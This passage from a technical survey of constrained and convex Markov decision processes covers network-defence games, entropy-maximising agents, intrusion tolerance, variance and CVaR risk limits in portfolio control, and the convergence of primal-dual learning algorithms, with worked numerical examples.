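The argument holds only if the attacker's intent changes the rewards but not the transitions. This is true for the two servers, where the defender alone decides which one to guard. But in an attack graph, an attacker looking for payment data will try different exploits from one who wants to stop production, so the network passes through different states. The same defence policy then has a different λ for each intent. One could include every λ in the optimisation, but requiring them all to come from the same policy adds a nonlinear constraint,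 and the permitted set is generally not convex.

An adversary who controls transitions complicates the problem further, because the most harmful choice can depend on where the run starts. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to that problem, the most harmful value of one transition probability is 0 from one starting state and 1 from another. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) extends the framework differently. It lets each player maximise a concave function of their own occupancy measure, while the other players' policies determine which occupancy measures are possible. Ordinary Markov games are the case where these functions are linear. Zhang and colleagues' game also has linear goals, but adds a hidden intent.

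### Unpredictability as a goal

In the long run, a defender can guard server 1 two thirds of the time and server 2 one third of the time either by choosing at random at each step, with those probabilities, or by repeating the pattern 1, 1, 2. But an attacker who notices the repeating pattern knows exactly when each server will be unguarded.

Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, make unpredictability the agent's goal. They maximise the entropy of the agent's path, whereas the exploration methods maximise the entropy of its distribution over states. A path that repeats 1, 1, 2 has zero entropy because an observer can predict every move.

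Acting as randomly as possible at each step does not always make the whole path as unpredictable as possible. Suppose one of two initial choices leads to a fork with two paths, and the other leads to a single path. Deciding by fair coin toss at each step gives the three paths probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Heading for the fork with probability 2/3 makes all three paths equally likely and raises the entropy to 1.58 bits.

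Let ν(s) be the expected number of visits to state s and η(s, s′) the expected number of moves from s to s′. For a policy that keeps the same rule at all times, the entropy of the path is

−Σ η(s, s′) log( η(s, s′) / ν(s) ).

Savas and colleagues show that this is concave in the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, which is an undiscounted version of λ. The agent must also complete a task, such as reaching a target without entering a forbidden cell, with at least a given probability. Once the state records the agent's progress on the task, this requirement is a linear limit. The problem is therefore a constrained convex MDP whose goal is not a sum of rewards.

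An agent can often raise its entropy without bound by wasting time. If it has a 50% chance of leaving a room at each step, its departure time has an entropy of 2 bits. This rises to 4.7 bits at 10% and 8.1 bits at 1%. Savas and colleagues therefore also limit the expected time until the agent completes its task. For tasks that never end, such as a permanent patrol, *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) maximises the average entropy per step instead.

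In one simulation, Savas and colleagues generated a random MDP with 200 states in which no policy could complete the task more than 75% of the time. An observer used yes-or-no questions to determine each of the agent's moves. The observer needed more questions when the required probability of success was lower. When the agent had to succeed only half the time, the observer needed twice as many questions as with an earlier method of randomising the agent's policy.

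Their other simulations were of robots crossing grids. They list software security as a possible application, since the maximum entropy also measures how much information a program can leak, but they did not test network defence. Their observer watches the agent but does not respond to it, and they leave responsive opponents for future work.

When the opponent does respond to the defender's strategy, the defender doesn't need a separate goal to behave randomly. The museum guard tosses a coin to minimise expected loss, because any predictable choice would help the thief. An entropy goal also leaves out the value of the targets. Guarding each server half of the time is the most unpredictable choice, but its worst-case loss is 3 instead of 2. An entropy goal is therefore most useful when the defender can't estimate what an attacker would gain.

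### A minimum level of availability

Online services have a natural safety limit, because they must stay available during an attack. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) presents TOLERANCE, a system that runs copies of a service on several computers, called nodes, and decides when to reset a node and when to add one. The service works correctly as long as at most f nodes have crashed or are under an attacker's control.

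Each node has a controller that can't directly observe whether an attacker has taken over the node. It estimates the probability from security alerts and resets the node when this probability exceeds a threshold. The controller minimises a single objective that penalises both slow recovery and frequent resets. A hard limit can also require a reset after a fixed number of steps, regardless of the alerts.

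A central controller minimises the average number of nodes, subject to a minimum availability (90% in the tests). Both quantities are long-run averages and linear in λ, so this is an ordinary constrained MDP. Hammar and Stadler solve it as a linear program, in under two minutes for up to 2,048 nodes. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal policy mixes two rules, each of which adds a node whenever the number of healthy nodes falls to its own threshold. Where the rules disagree, the controller adds a node with a fixed probability. It needs this randomness to meet its limit exactly, as the fast-or-slow agent did.

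Unlike the simulated attack graphs, the tests used real software on 13 physical servers. The researchers carried out ten types of intrusion, including password guessing and attacks on known software flaws. The results below are for three initial nodes and resets at least every 15 one-minute steps, except in the last row.

| Strategy | Availability | Steps until recovery | Share of steps with a reset |
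|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Resets every 15 steps | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Same, plus new nodes after many alerts | 95% | 5.4 | 5% |
| No resets or new nodes | 8% | 1,000 | 0% |

TOLERANCE recovered about four times as fast as the periodic strategies, but it reset nodes more often. Its advantage in availability was small here and almost disappeared with nine initial nodes, but it was much larger when the periodic strategies reset nodes less often. The availability limit probably had little influence on these results, since the system reached 99% availability and needed only 90%. Nodes rarely crashed in the tests, and Hammar and Stadler note that adding nodes helps mainly when crashes are frequent.

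A 90% average is also a weak guarantee, because it would permit a continuous outage of more than five weeks each year. A power grid's control system would also need a limit on the length of each outage. The state could include a counter that tracks how long the current outage has lasted.

Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that an attacker could trigger false alerts to cause needless resets. Their model cannot account for this because it treats attacks as random events with fixed probabilities. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) recasts the problem as a game and proves that equilibria exist under the constraints. Other models have no explicit constraints. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025), for example, weighs maintenance costs against the risk of a security failure. It finds that responding to every stage of an intrusion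 can be worse in the long run than occasional resets, even with perfect detection.

### Choosing a reward for a simulated defender

Most learning agents for network defence train in simulators called cyber gyms, with a fixed reward that combines many penalties. In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) tested whether simpler rewards work better. Their simulated network was a chain of 2 to 50 nodes. At each step, the attacker struck with 90% probability, and every attack succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a node or, in some tests, place a decoy.

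The study compared three reward functions: +1 whenever no node was compromised, −1 for each compromised node, and −1 only when every node was compromised. It trained 25 agents for each combination and tested each agent in 1,000 runs. The table shows the average number of compromised nodes per step in the 50-node network, including nodes that the defender restored before the step ended.

| Who moves first, and whether decoys are available | Reward for a clean network | Penalty per node | Penalty for total loss |
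|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, no decoys | 0.90 | 7.68 | 19.72 |
| Defender, no decoys | 12.68 | 8.30 | 26.48 |
| Attacker, decoys | 0.90 | 12.53 | 22.84 |
| Defender, decoys | 1.36 | 8.42 | 24.33 |

When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, and every agent trained with the clean-network reward reached it. Agents trained with the per-node penalty scored far lower, even though both rewards have the same ideal policy, which is to restore each node before the step ends. The gap therefore reflects how easily agents learn from each reward, not what a cumulative reward can express. The clean-network reward did worse only in the second row, where the attacker usually moves last. The network is then rarely clean at the end of a step, so the agent rarely receives a reward.

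In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) added a second learning algorithm, a random order of moves and a more realistic simulator with 13 computers and 145 defensive actions. In that simulator, the clean-network reward again led to the lowest average number of compromised computers per step, 1.29 against 1.41 for the standard reward. They conclude that simple rewards also lead to less risky policies.

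Their results for the larger simulator only partly support this. In the worst 5% of runs, the clean-network agents averaged 3.11 compromised computers, compared with 2.02 for agents with the standard reward. They also let the attacker disrupt the most important server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03. But the attacker gained high-level access to computers in that server's part of the network only 0.33 times per run, compared with 8.12.

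Which defender is better depends on how much harm each event does. A defender who can't quantify the harm from a disrupted server could limit such disruptions directly. Bates and colleagues use CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, only to evaluate finished policies, and suggest limiting it during training as future work.

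## Investment risk: variance and tail-loss limits

CVaR, which Bates and colleagues used to judge the worst runs of a network defender, comes from finance, where investors weigh possible losses against average profit. Papers on convex MDPs often cite such risk-sensitive goals as a reason to go beyond sums of rewards. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) puts them first in a list that also includes entropy, imitation and fairness. However, the paper's theory assumes a concave goal and limits of the form h(λ) ≥ 0 with h concave, and its experiment concerns queues, not investments. Variance and CVaR, two standard measures of investment risk, are nonlinear in λ, but minimizing or capping either one requires a convex function where this theory needs a concave one.

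### Variance when the agent randomises

Let r(s, a) be the profit from one step. If one picks a step at random according to λ, the average profit is ⟨r, λ⟩ and the average squared profit is ⟨r², λ⟩, where r² squares each entry of r. The per-step variance is therefore

Var(λ) = ⟨r², λ⟩ − ⟨r, λ⟩².

The first term is linear in λ and the second is minus a square, so the variance is concave. Mixing two occupancy measures with weights w and 1 − w shows what this means:

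Var = w Var₁ + (1 − w) Var₂ + w(1 − w)(m₁ − m₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their average profits. The last term is never negative, so a mixture varies at least as much as its parts do on average.

Suppose one action always pays 0 and another always pays 10. Each has a variance of 0, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss at every step gives a variance of 25. A variance cap of 10 therefore permits either action alone but forbids the even mixture. If p is the share of steps that pay 10, the cap permits p only when it is at most 11.3% or at least 88.7%. An agent that starts at p = 0 and raises p gradually would have to stop at 11.3%, even though the cap also permits always taking the better action.

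*Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) had already given the variance formula and noted that it is not convex. Amrit Singh Bedi and Alec Koppel co-wrote both that paper and the 2023 paper that lists risk as a motive for the convex theory.

Subtracting the variance from the profit, with a penalty weight μ, causes the same problem. At μ = 0.2, the score in the example is 10p − 20p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0, falls to −1.25 at p = 1/4 and rises to 10 at p = 1. An agent that makes only small changes can therefore get stuck at p = 0, a local maximum with a lower score than p = 1. A concave goal has no such inferior local maxima.

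But this goal does not need a convex MDP at all. The variance is also the smallest average squared distance of the profit from any fixed number y, so

⟨r, λ⟩ − μ Var(λ) = max over y of ⟨r − μ(r − y)², λ⟩.

For each y, the right side is an ordinary cumulative reward, up to the factor 1 − γ. A designer can try many values of y, solve an ordinary MDP for each and keep the best result. At y = 10 the better action earns 10 and the other earns −20, so the agent picks the better one. Some fixed reward therefore leads to the same behaviour, even though the goal as written is not a sum of rewards. A cap V on the variance works similarly. A policy meets the cap if ⟨(r − y)², λ⟩ ≤ V for some y, and for each y this is an ordinary linear constraint.

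### Dividing money instead of tossing a coin

Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952 made variance the usual measure of investment risk. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Markowitz's decision variables are the percentages of money in each security. If w lists these percentages and Σ lists the variances and covariances of the returns, the portfolio's variance is wᵀΣw, which is convex in w.

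An investor who puts half of the money into an asset that pays 0 and half into one that pays 10 always receives 5, with no variance. Tossing a coin to decide which asset gets all the money gives 0 or 10. Splitting the money also gives a lower variance than choosing at random when the assets themselves are risky. Suppose two independent shares each return 0% or 20% with equal probability, a variance of 100. Splitting the money equally between them halves the variance to 50, while putting everything into one share chosen at random leaves it at 100.

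In an MDP, an action can be a whole portfolio. Splitting the money equally between two assets is then a single action, while tossing a coin to decide which asset gets all the money is a random choice between two other actions. Averaging two occupancy measures always randomizes between actions, as the coin toss does, instead of splitting the money, so the benefit of diversification does not make a variance limit convex in the occupancy measure λ.

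### Tail losses and the threshold

Variance counts unexpected gains as risk, whereas CVaR looks only at large losses. If ℓ(s, a) is the loss from one step, the average loss in the worst fraction β of steps is

CVaR(λ) = min over t of { t + ⟨max(0, ℓ − t), λ⟩ / β }.

The minimizing threshold t is the loss that separates the worst fraction from the rest. For a fixed t, the expression in braces is linear in λ, so its minimum over t is concave in λ, like the variance. A limit on CVaR therefore permits every λ that satisfies the linear limit for at least one t. Each t gives a convex set of permitted λ, but the union of these sets need not be convex.

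A hypothetical investor can pay 2 at each step for full protection against a crash. Without protection, the investor loses 20 on 1% of the steps and nothing on the others. The table gives the average loss in the worst tenth of steps.

| Strategy | Losses | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always protect everything | 2 on every step | 2.0 |
| Never protect | 20 on 1% of steps, otherwise 0 | 2.0 |
| Protect everything on a random half of the steps | 20 on 0.5%, 2 on 50%, otherwise 0 | 2.9 |
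| Always protect half of the investment | 11 on 1% of steps, otherwise 1 | 2.0 |

A CVaR limit of 2.5 allows the first two strategies but not the third. The linear limit permits protection on at most 2.8% of the steps at t = 0 and requires it on at least 72% at t = 2. No threshold t permits a share between 2.8% and 72%. Protecting half of the investment is allowed because it divides the money without randomising.

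*Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (Hu, Pesenti and Shi, 2026) proves that this advantage also holds for continuous trading with a limit on the CVaR of the loss at the end of the investment period. If one strategy holds positions halfway between those of two others at every moment, its wealth is also halfway between theirs in every scenario. The CVaR is therefore convex in the positions, even when the investor faces risks that no traded asset can offset.

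Hu and colleagues' method solves an ordinary control problem, without a risk limit, for a given threshold and penalty weight. An inner search finds the best threshold, and an outer search adjusts the weight until the strategy just meets the limit. They prove that this converges to the best strategy if at least one strategy keeps risk strictly below the limit.

In the simulated markets, an investor under a binding limit cut risky holdings after losses, but kept them after gains and sometimes increased them near the end of the investment period. The strategy therefore has to depend on current wealth. The proof did not cover one of the four markets, because the investor's own trades there moved prices in proportion to the square root of trading speed.

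### The risk of one step and of a whole run

Both formulas in λ measure how much the profit varies between steps. An investor may care more about the total after a year, which λ does not determine. The stay-or-switch example shows how far the two can differ. Each step in state A pays 0 and each step in state B pays 1, over ten steps with a random starting state. On average, all three policies below spend half their time in each state and earn a total of 5.

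| Policy | Variance per step | Variance of the total | Average total, worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.25 | 25 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Always switch | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |

In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) call the per-step variance "reward volatility" and prove that the variance of the discounted total is at most the reward volatility divided by (1 − γ)². For ten undiscounted steps, the factor is 10² = 100, which gives a bound of 25. Always staying reaches this bound. A limit on the per-step variance therefore also limits the total's variance, but it can be much stricter than necessary. Guaranteeing a total variance of at most 2.5 this way would require a per-step variance of at most 0.025, which excludes the coin toss and constant switching.

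Bisi and colleagues want to limit the per-step variance itself, which they call reward volatility, because banks monitor their positions daily. In one of their examples, two strategies always end with a total of zero, but one has gains and losses ten times as large along the way. The variance of the total is zero for both, but that strategy's reward volatility is 100 times as high as the other's. The difference would matter to a trading desk with a daily loss limit.

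A third option is to measure each decision's risk separately. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a statistical model of how assets move together to compute the CVaR of the next period's loss for every state and action. The reward is the change in the investor's utility minus a multiple of that CVaR. Because this penalty depends only on the state and action, the objective is still an ordinary cumulative reward. In the crash-protection example, the penalty is 2 for either action, so a random mixture also has an average penalty of 2, although the CVaR of all its steps together is 2.9.

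### What a larger state can repair

If the state includes W, the money earned so far, then the distribution of the final W is a linear function of λ in this larger problem. The variance of the final W is the average of W² minus the square of the average of W. This has the same form as the per-step variance, so it is also concave in λ, and capping it may not give a convex set.

In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove that maximising the average total under such a cap is NP-hard. In their proof, half of the runs end at once with a total of zero. In the others, the agent adds or subtracts each number in a list of whole numbers. The variance can be zero only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums, a problem much like the one in the proof by Santos and colleagues. They also give an exact algorithm for policies that may use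 the running total. Its running time grows with the size of the rewards, and it is practical when there are few possible totals.

Another of their examples raises doubts about variance as a limit. An agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the variance must be zero, an agent that remembers its first reward can take 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, for a total of 1. Always taking 1 would give a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse and is better half the time. The variance limit therefore forces the agent to turn down extra money after a high first reward. A limit on the CVaR of losses doesn't have this effect, because extra money in a good run can't raise the average loss in the bad ones.

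An investor can also express risk aversion through a utility function U that assigns less value to each extra dollar than to the one before. The goal is then to maximize the average of U(W) at the end. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that recording W in the state is enough to handle such goals. U(W) then becomes an ordinary reward for the last step, so the designer needs a larger state but not a convex MDP.

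### Learning the threshold together with the policy

Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of measures that includes CVaR. For an uncertain reward Z, they have the form

max over t of { t + E[ g(Z − t) ] },

where g is a utility function. One can think of t as an amount the investor counts on, with g valuing whatever comes above or below it. If g(u) = −max(0, −u)/β, the result is the average of the worst fraction β of rewards. If g(u) = u − μu², the best t is the average reward and the result is the mean minus μ times the variance, although this g eventually falls as u grows, so it makes sense only over a limited range of rewards.

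In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) apply these measures to single steps. They interpret the per-step CVaR as the CVaR of the reward at the random stopping step that defines λ. As β approaches zero, this CVaR approaches the worst reward that can occur at any step, so a limit on it approaches a hard limit.

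Their algorithm has an outer loop around a standard reinforcement learning method:

1. For the current thresholds and penalty weights, train a policy on the modified rewards.
2. Run the policy and raise the weight of any limit that it breaks.
3. Move each threshold slightly in the direction that improves the penalised score.

For a fixed threshold, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP. If some policy meets the limits with room to spare, the right penalty weight gives the value of the best permitted policy. Lee and colleagues extend this result to the search over thresholds by assuming that such a policy exists for every threshold in a region that contains the best ones. Whether the result holds without this assumption is an open question.

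The search over thresholds can still stop at a poor solution. In the crash-protection example with a limit of 2.5, a search that starts at t = 2 finds a policy that buys protection on 72% of the steps, with an average loss of 1.5. Any small change to the threshold makes the result worse. But at t = 0, never buying protection also meets the limit, with an average loss of 0.2. Between thresholds of about 0.56 and 1.94, no policy meets the linear limit, so small steps can't lead from one solution to the other.

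The proof therefore guarantees convergence only to a point where small changes to the thresholds bring little improvement. The number of rounds can grow as 1/ε⁸, and each round requires a nearly optimal policy.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not investments. In four navigation tasks, an agent without limits broke the safety rules between 38 and 207 times per run. Their agent had no violations in its last ten evaluation runs, though ten runs are too few to rule out rare ones. Its reward was 35% to 89% lower than that of the agent without limits in three tasks and higher in the fourth.

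*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) also treats the threshold as a variable, applying it to the total cost of a run. The method updates the threshold fastest, the policy more slowly and the penalty weight slowest. The threshold rises whenever the cost exceeds it in more than the chosen fraction of runs.

One version also adds the remaining allowance to the state. The allowance starts at the threshold and shrinks with every cost, and a run that ends with a negative allowance incurs a final penalty proportional to the shortfall. For a fixed threshold and weight, the goal is then to minimize an ordinary cumulative cost. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, though not necessarily the best one overall, if some policy stays strictly within the limit and the step sizes shrink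 suitably.

In the first test, a buyer decided at each of up to 20 steps whether to accept the current price or wait. The price doubled with 65% probability and halved otherwise. The problem is equivalent to deciding when to exercise an American option, which its owner can use at any time before it expires. The average cost in the worst 5% of runs could not exceed 3.

| Method | Average cost | Average cost, worst 5% |
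|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.34 | 2.21 |

Both constrained methods met the limit, but they were more cautious than it required. The constrained policy gradient method had almost the same cost in every run, and that cost averaged 70% more than without the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute the excess caution to local optima. They suggest mixing the cautious policy with the unconstrained one until the limit is just met, and justify this by the convexity of CVaR. But CVaR is convex when the costs themselves are averaged, and it is concave when a policy is picked at random for each run. Linear interpolation between the policy gradient methods would allow the unconstrained policy in 41% of runs. Because of the concavity, the true share can't be higher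 and may be lower.

Their other test used an advertising simulator built from a large company's website data. The agent had to keep the average number of clicks in the worst 5% of cases at 0.12 or more. The methods with this limit reached 0.126 and 0.137, but their overall average clicks were 28% and 56% lower than those of the same methods without it.

### Reward volatility on market data

Bisi and colleagues tested their approach in finance. They maximise the average reward minus μ times the reward volatility by replacing each step's reward r with r − μ(r − J)², where J is the current policy's average reward. This is the earlier formula with y set to J, which changes as the policy improves.

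The main algorithm, TRVO, limits the size of each policy change so that the score should never fall. The score is convex in λ, which can trap a learner at a local maximum but also means that a straight-line estimate of a change's effect is never too high. The guarantee applies to an ideal version of the algorithm, and the practical version relies on approximations.

In a simulated portfolio, the agent divided money between a safe asset and one that paid more but could default and could not be sold early. A simpler version of the algorithm achieved almost the same trade-off between average profit and variance of total profit as a method designed to limit that variance, and it did better on reward volatility.

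The second test used daily prices of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the 1980s to 2019. In each 50-day episode, the agent saw the price changes of the past ten days and could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out of the market. It paid a fee for each change of position. TRVO gave a better trade-off between profit and volatility than a standard algorithm with a risk-averse transformation of each reward. But Bisi and colleagues leave for future work a test on data unlike the training data, so the results don't show that the agent would have made money in later years. Both tests also penalized volatility but set no limit on it.

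### Limits on positions and orders

Many investment rules restrict what an agent may hold, regardless of how its losses are distributed. A common rule forbids short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. In a model, this rule is a hard limit that requires every position to be zero or more at all times.

Several papers from 2026 combine a ban on short selling with reinforcement learning. *Dynamic mean-variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (2026) describes itself as the first to do so for Markowitz's trade-off in continuous time. This is difficult because a learning agent usually explores by adding Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to its positions, which sometimes makes them negative.

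An agent that explores by adding Gaussian noise to its positions can sell short by chance, so *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints* (2026) requires only the average position to be non-negative during training. After training, the agent stops exploring and holds the most likely position, which for Gaussian noise equals the average, so it never sells short. *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2026) proves, for a market that switches between regimes, that training with such noise can still recover the best portfolio without short sales. An investor who may not sell short would have to do this training in a simulation or on past data.

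US law also requires checks on individual orders. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to stop certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake.

An expected-cost limit cannot replace such a control. Suppose a broker sets a maximum of $1 million per order. An agent that sends 999 orders of $100,000 and one of $50 million has an average order size of about $150,000, far below the maximum, but the control must still stop the large order. The natural design is a filter between the learned policy and the exchange, like the safety filters in driving and the rules engine in New York's tax system. If the threshold applies to all of a customer's open orders together,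 the filter must track them, and the agent needs that information in its state to account for possible rejections when it plans.

A CVaR limit caps tail loss. Hu and colleagues argue that regulators and trading desks may set such a cap, and that an arbitrary penalty in the objective does not ensure that an investor stays below it. But an investor can meet a limit on year-end loss and still place an order today that the broker has to reject.

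### Risk measures that are convex in λ

Some measures of caution do fit the theory. Zhang and colleagues maximise cumulative reward minus a penalty on λ, and this problem is a convex MDP whenever the penalty is convex. One of their penalties is the KL divergence from a reference occupancy measure, such as one estimated from an experienced trader's decisions. Limiting this divergence would keep the agent's behaviour close to the trader's while the agent looks for higher profits.

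Another penalty keeps the agent in a safe set for at least a share 1 − δ of the time:

−log( λ(safe) − (1 − δ) ).

This penalty grows without bound as the safe share falls towards 1 − δ. With δ = 5%, an investor could use it to keep a fund's borrowing below a chosen level more than 95% of the time. A third penalty is the largest share of time that the agent spends in any one of several dangerous sets. It is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, whereas CVaR is a minimum of linear functions. This third penalty could discourage a fund from holding any one of several hard-to-sell positions for too long.

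These penalties depend on where the agent spends its time, not on how much money it may lose. If the reference is a stock index, a fund that copies the index exactly has a distance of zero, but it still loses 30% when the index falls 30%.

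## How constrained convex problems are solved

An agent that must imitate an expert who speeds 40% of the time, but may itself speed at most 30% of the time, has to solve a constrained convex MDP, in which the goal is to maximise f(λ) subject to g(λ) ≤ 0. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the problem is small, a general-purpose convex solver can find the best λ, and the policy can be computed from it. A grid of 200 by 200 cells with five actions has 200,000 unknowns, one per state-action pair. That is probably still manageable, but traffic has far too many unknowns. Ying and colleagues therefore train a policy with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, instead of solving for λ.

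### Hidden convexity

The objective stops being concave when we switch from λ to the policy's parameters. Suppose the fast-or-slow agent has a single real parameter θ and goes fast with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the usual softmax rule for two actions. The imitation score −(p − 0.4)² is concave in p but not in θ. It is −0.231 at θ = 2, −0.339 at θ = 4 and −0.357 at θ = 6. The score at the midpoint, θ = 4, is lower than the average of the scores at the two ends, −0.294, which is impossible for a concave function.

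In this example the damage is small. Since p rises steadily with θ, the score still has only one peak, but its slope at θ = 6 is so slight that learning starts slowly. In general, standard results for problems of this form guarantee only a point where small changes bring no improvement, and reaching one to within ε can take on the order of 1/ε⁶ rounds.

Ying and colleagues prove a stronger result because the problem is still convex in λ, even though the algorithm works with θ. The penalised score f(λ) − μg(λ) is concave, so moving a small fraction ε of the way from the current λ to the best permitted one closes at least a fraction ε of the gap in score. With μ = 0.2, for example, the speeding agent scores −0.26 at p = 0.8 and −0.01 at the best permitted value, p = 0.3. Moving a tenth of the way, to p = 0.75, raises the score to −0.2125 and closes 19% of the gap. If parameters close to the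 current ones produce this new λ, an ordinary gradient step does almost as well. The learner therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum below the best score, as long as the policy class contains policies that produce the intermediate values of λ.

### Slater's condition

The algorithm replaces the limit with a penalty weight μ that changes during training. This can work only if a suitable finite weight exists, which Slater's condition guarantees. The condition requires some policy to satisfy the limit by a margin of at least ξ > 0, so that g(λ) ≤ −ξ.

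As in an ordinary constrained MDP, the highest penalised score at the right weight μ\* then equals the best permitted score, F\*. The condition also limits how large μ\* can be. If the safe policy scores F₀, its penalised score at μ\* is at least F₀ + μ\*ξ. That can't exceed the highest penalised score, so

μ\* ≤ (F\* − F₀)/ξ.

An agent that never speeds scores −0.16 and stays 0.3 below the limit, while the best permitted agent scores −0.01. The right value of the weight μ is therefore at most 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, and its actual value is 0.2. The algorithm keeps μ within a fixed range by using a similar cap with some slack added.

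Tight limits also take more rounds to guarantee because they raise the cap. When ξ is small, halving it roughly doubles the cap. The proven bound on violations contains the square of the cap, so the same guarantee can then require 64 times as many rounds. If a hard limit is written as a ceiling of zero, the formula gives no cap.

### Two rounds by hand

Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

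1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Estimate λ from the discounted share of visits to each state-action pair.
3. Give each pair a temporary reward, the gradient of f − μg at the estimated λ.
4. Use the same runs to change the policy slightly in the direction that increases this reward.
5. Add η g(λ) to μ, where η is a step size, and keep the result between zero and the cap.

The fourth step can use REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it. The fifth step adjusts μ as Yang and Spaan's CEM does, but with a cap.

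For the speeding agent, the temporary reward is 0.8 − 2p − μ for a fast step and 0 for a slow one. Suppose p itself is the parameter and the estimates are exact. The agent starts at p = 0.8 and μ = 0, with step sizes of 0.25 for p and 0.2 for μ.

| Start of round | p | μ | Reward for a fast step | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
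| 3 | 0.475 | 0.16 | −0.31 | 0.175 |

In the first round, p falls by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and μ rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In the second, p falls by 0.125 and μ rises by 0.06. After seven rounds, p drops just below 0.3. It then settles at 0.3, and μ settles at 0.2.

Estimates of λ from real runs are noisy, and a nonlinear g turns that noise into a systematic error. If g is a distance from an expert's λ, the noise tends to make the learner look further away than it is. By Jensen's inequality, the average estimate of this distance is never too low, apart from the effect of cutting the runs short. As a result, μ rises somewhat too fast, which errs on the side of caution. Ying and colleagues also describe a way to compute the gradient without estimating λ, but it requires solving a separate game in every round.

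### How fast the errors shrink

With exact gradients, both the average shortfall in score and the average violation over T rounds shrink like T^(−1/3), so making them ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many rounds. If f is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards at least as much as some parabola in every direction, the rate improves to T^(−1/2) and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds. The negative squared distance to an expert's λ is strongly concave, unlike cumulative reward.

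The bound on violations follows largely from the update of μ. Since μ starts at zero and each round adds η g(λ) to it, the violations add up to at most the final μ divided by η, unless μ hits its cap. In the first two rounds above, the violations of 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 0.8, which equals 0.16/0.2. The theorem sets η to T^(−2/3), so the average violation over T rounds is at most the cap times T^(−1/3). A larger η would lower this bound, but μ would then change too fast for the policy to keep up.

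The proven bounds can be very loose. For the speeding agent, the bound on the average violation after 1,000 rounds with the prescribed step sizes is about 0.68, only slightly below the largest possible violation of 0.7. The actual average, starting from p = 0.8, is about 0.02.

In their 2024 version, Ying and colleagues analyse learning from sampled runs. Their algorithm collects only one run per round, and an estimate of λ from that run alone would be extremely noisy. It therefore keeps a running estimate and corrects it each time the policy changes. It reweights the new run by how likely that run would have been under the previous policy, and the difference between the weighted and unweighted counts shows how λ has changed.

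The errors then shrink like T^(−1/4) on average, so reaching an error of ε takes about ε^(−4) samples, and halving the error takes 16 times as many. The runs can be short. With γ = 0.9 and a million rounds, each run needs 66 steps. Strong concavity no longer helps, because the method has to make small updates to limit the reweighting.

### Can the policy represent everything?

All these rates assume that the policy class can represent every policy, at least arbitrarily closely. They also assume that, near any current policy, each λ corresponds to one set of parameters, and that a change in λ changes those parameters by at most a constant multiple of its size, with the same constant everywhere.

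These conditions hold if each action probability is its own parameter and every policy spends at least a fixed positive share d₀ of its time in every state. With A actions, the factor is then at most √(2(1 + A))/d₀. On a grid of 200 by 200 cells with five actions, a uniformly random start and γ = 0.99, d₀ is 0.01/40,000, so this formula gives a factor of about 14 million. The bounds contain the square of this factor.

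For softmax policies the conditions are harder to meet. Ying and colleagues (2024) write that their assumption can accommodate such policies, with parameters that can take any real value. But in the fast-or-slow problem with one parameter, the assumption would require p to change by at least a fixed amount for each unit of θ, which would soon take p outside the range from 0 to 1. Under softmax, p changes more slowly as it nears 0, so lowering it from 1% to 0.1% takes as large a change in θ as lowering it from 50% to 9%. Restricting θ to a bounded range avoids the problem, but then the agent can't come arbitrarily close to "always slow", so the class no longer represents every policy.

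### The navigation experiment

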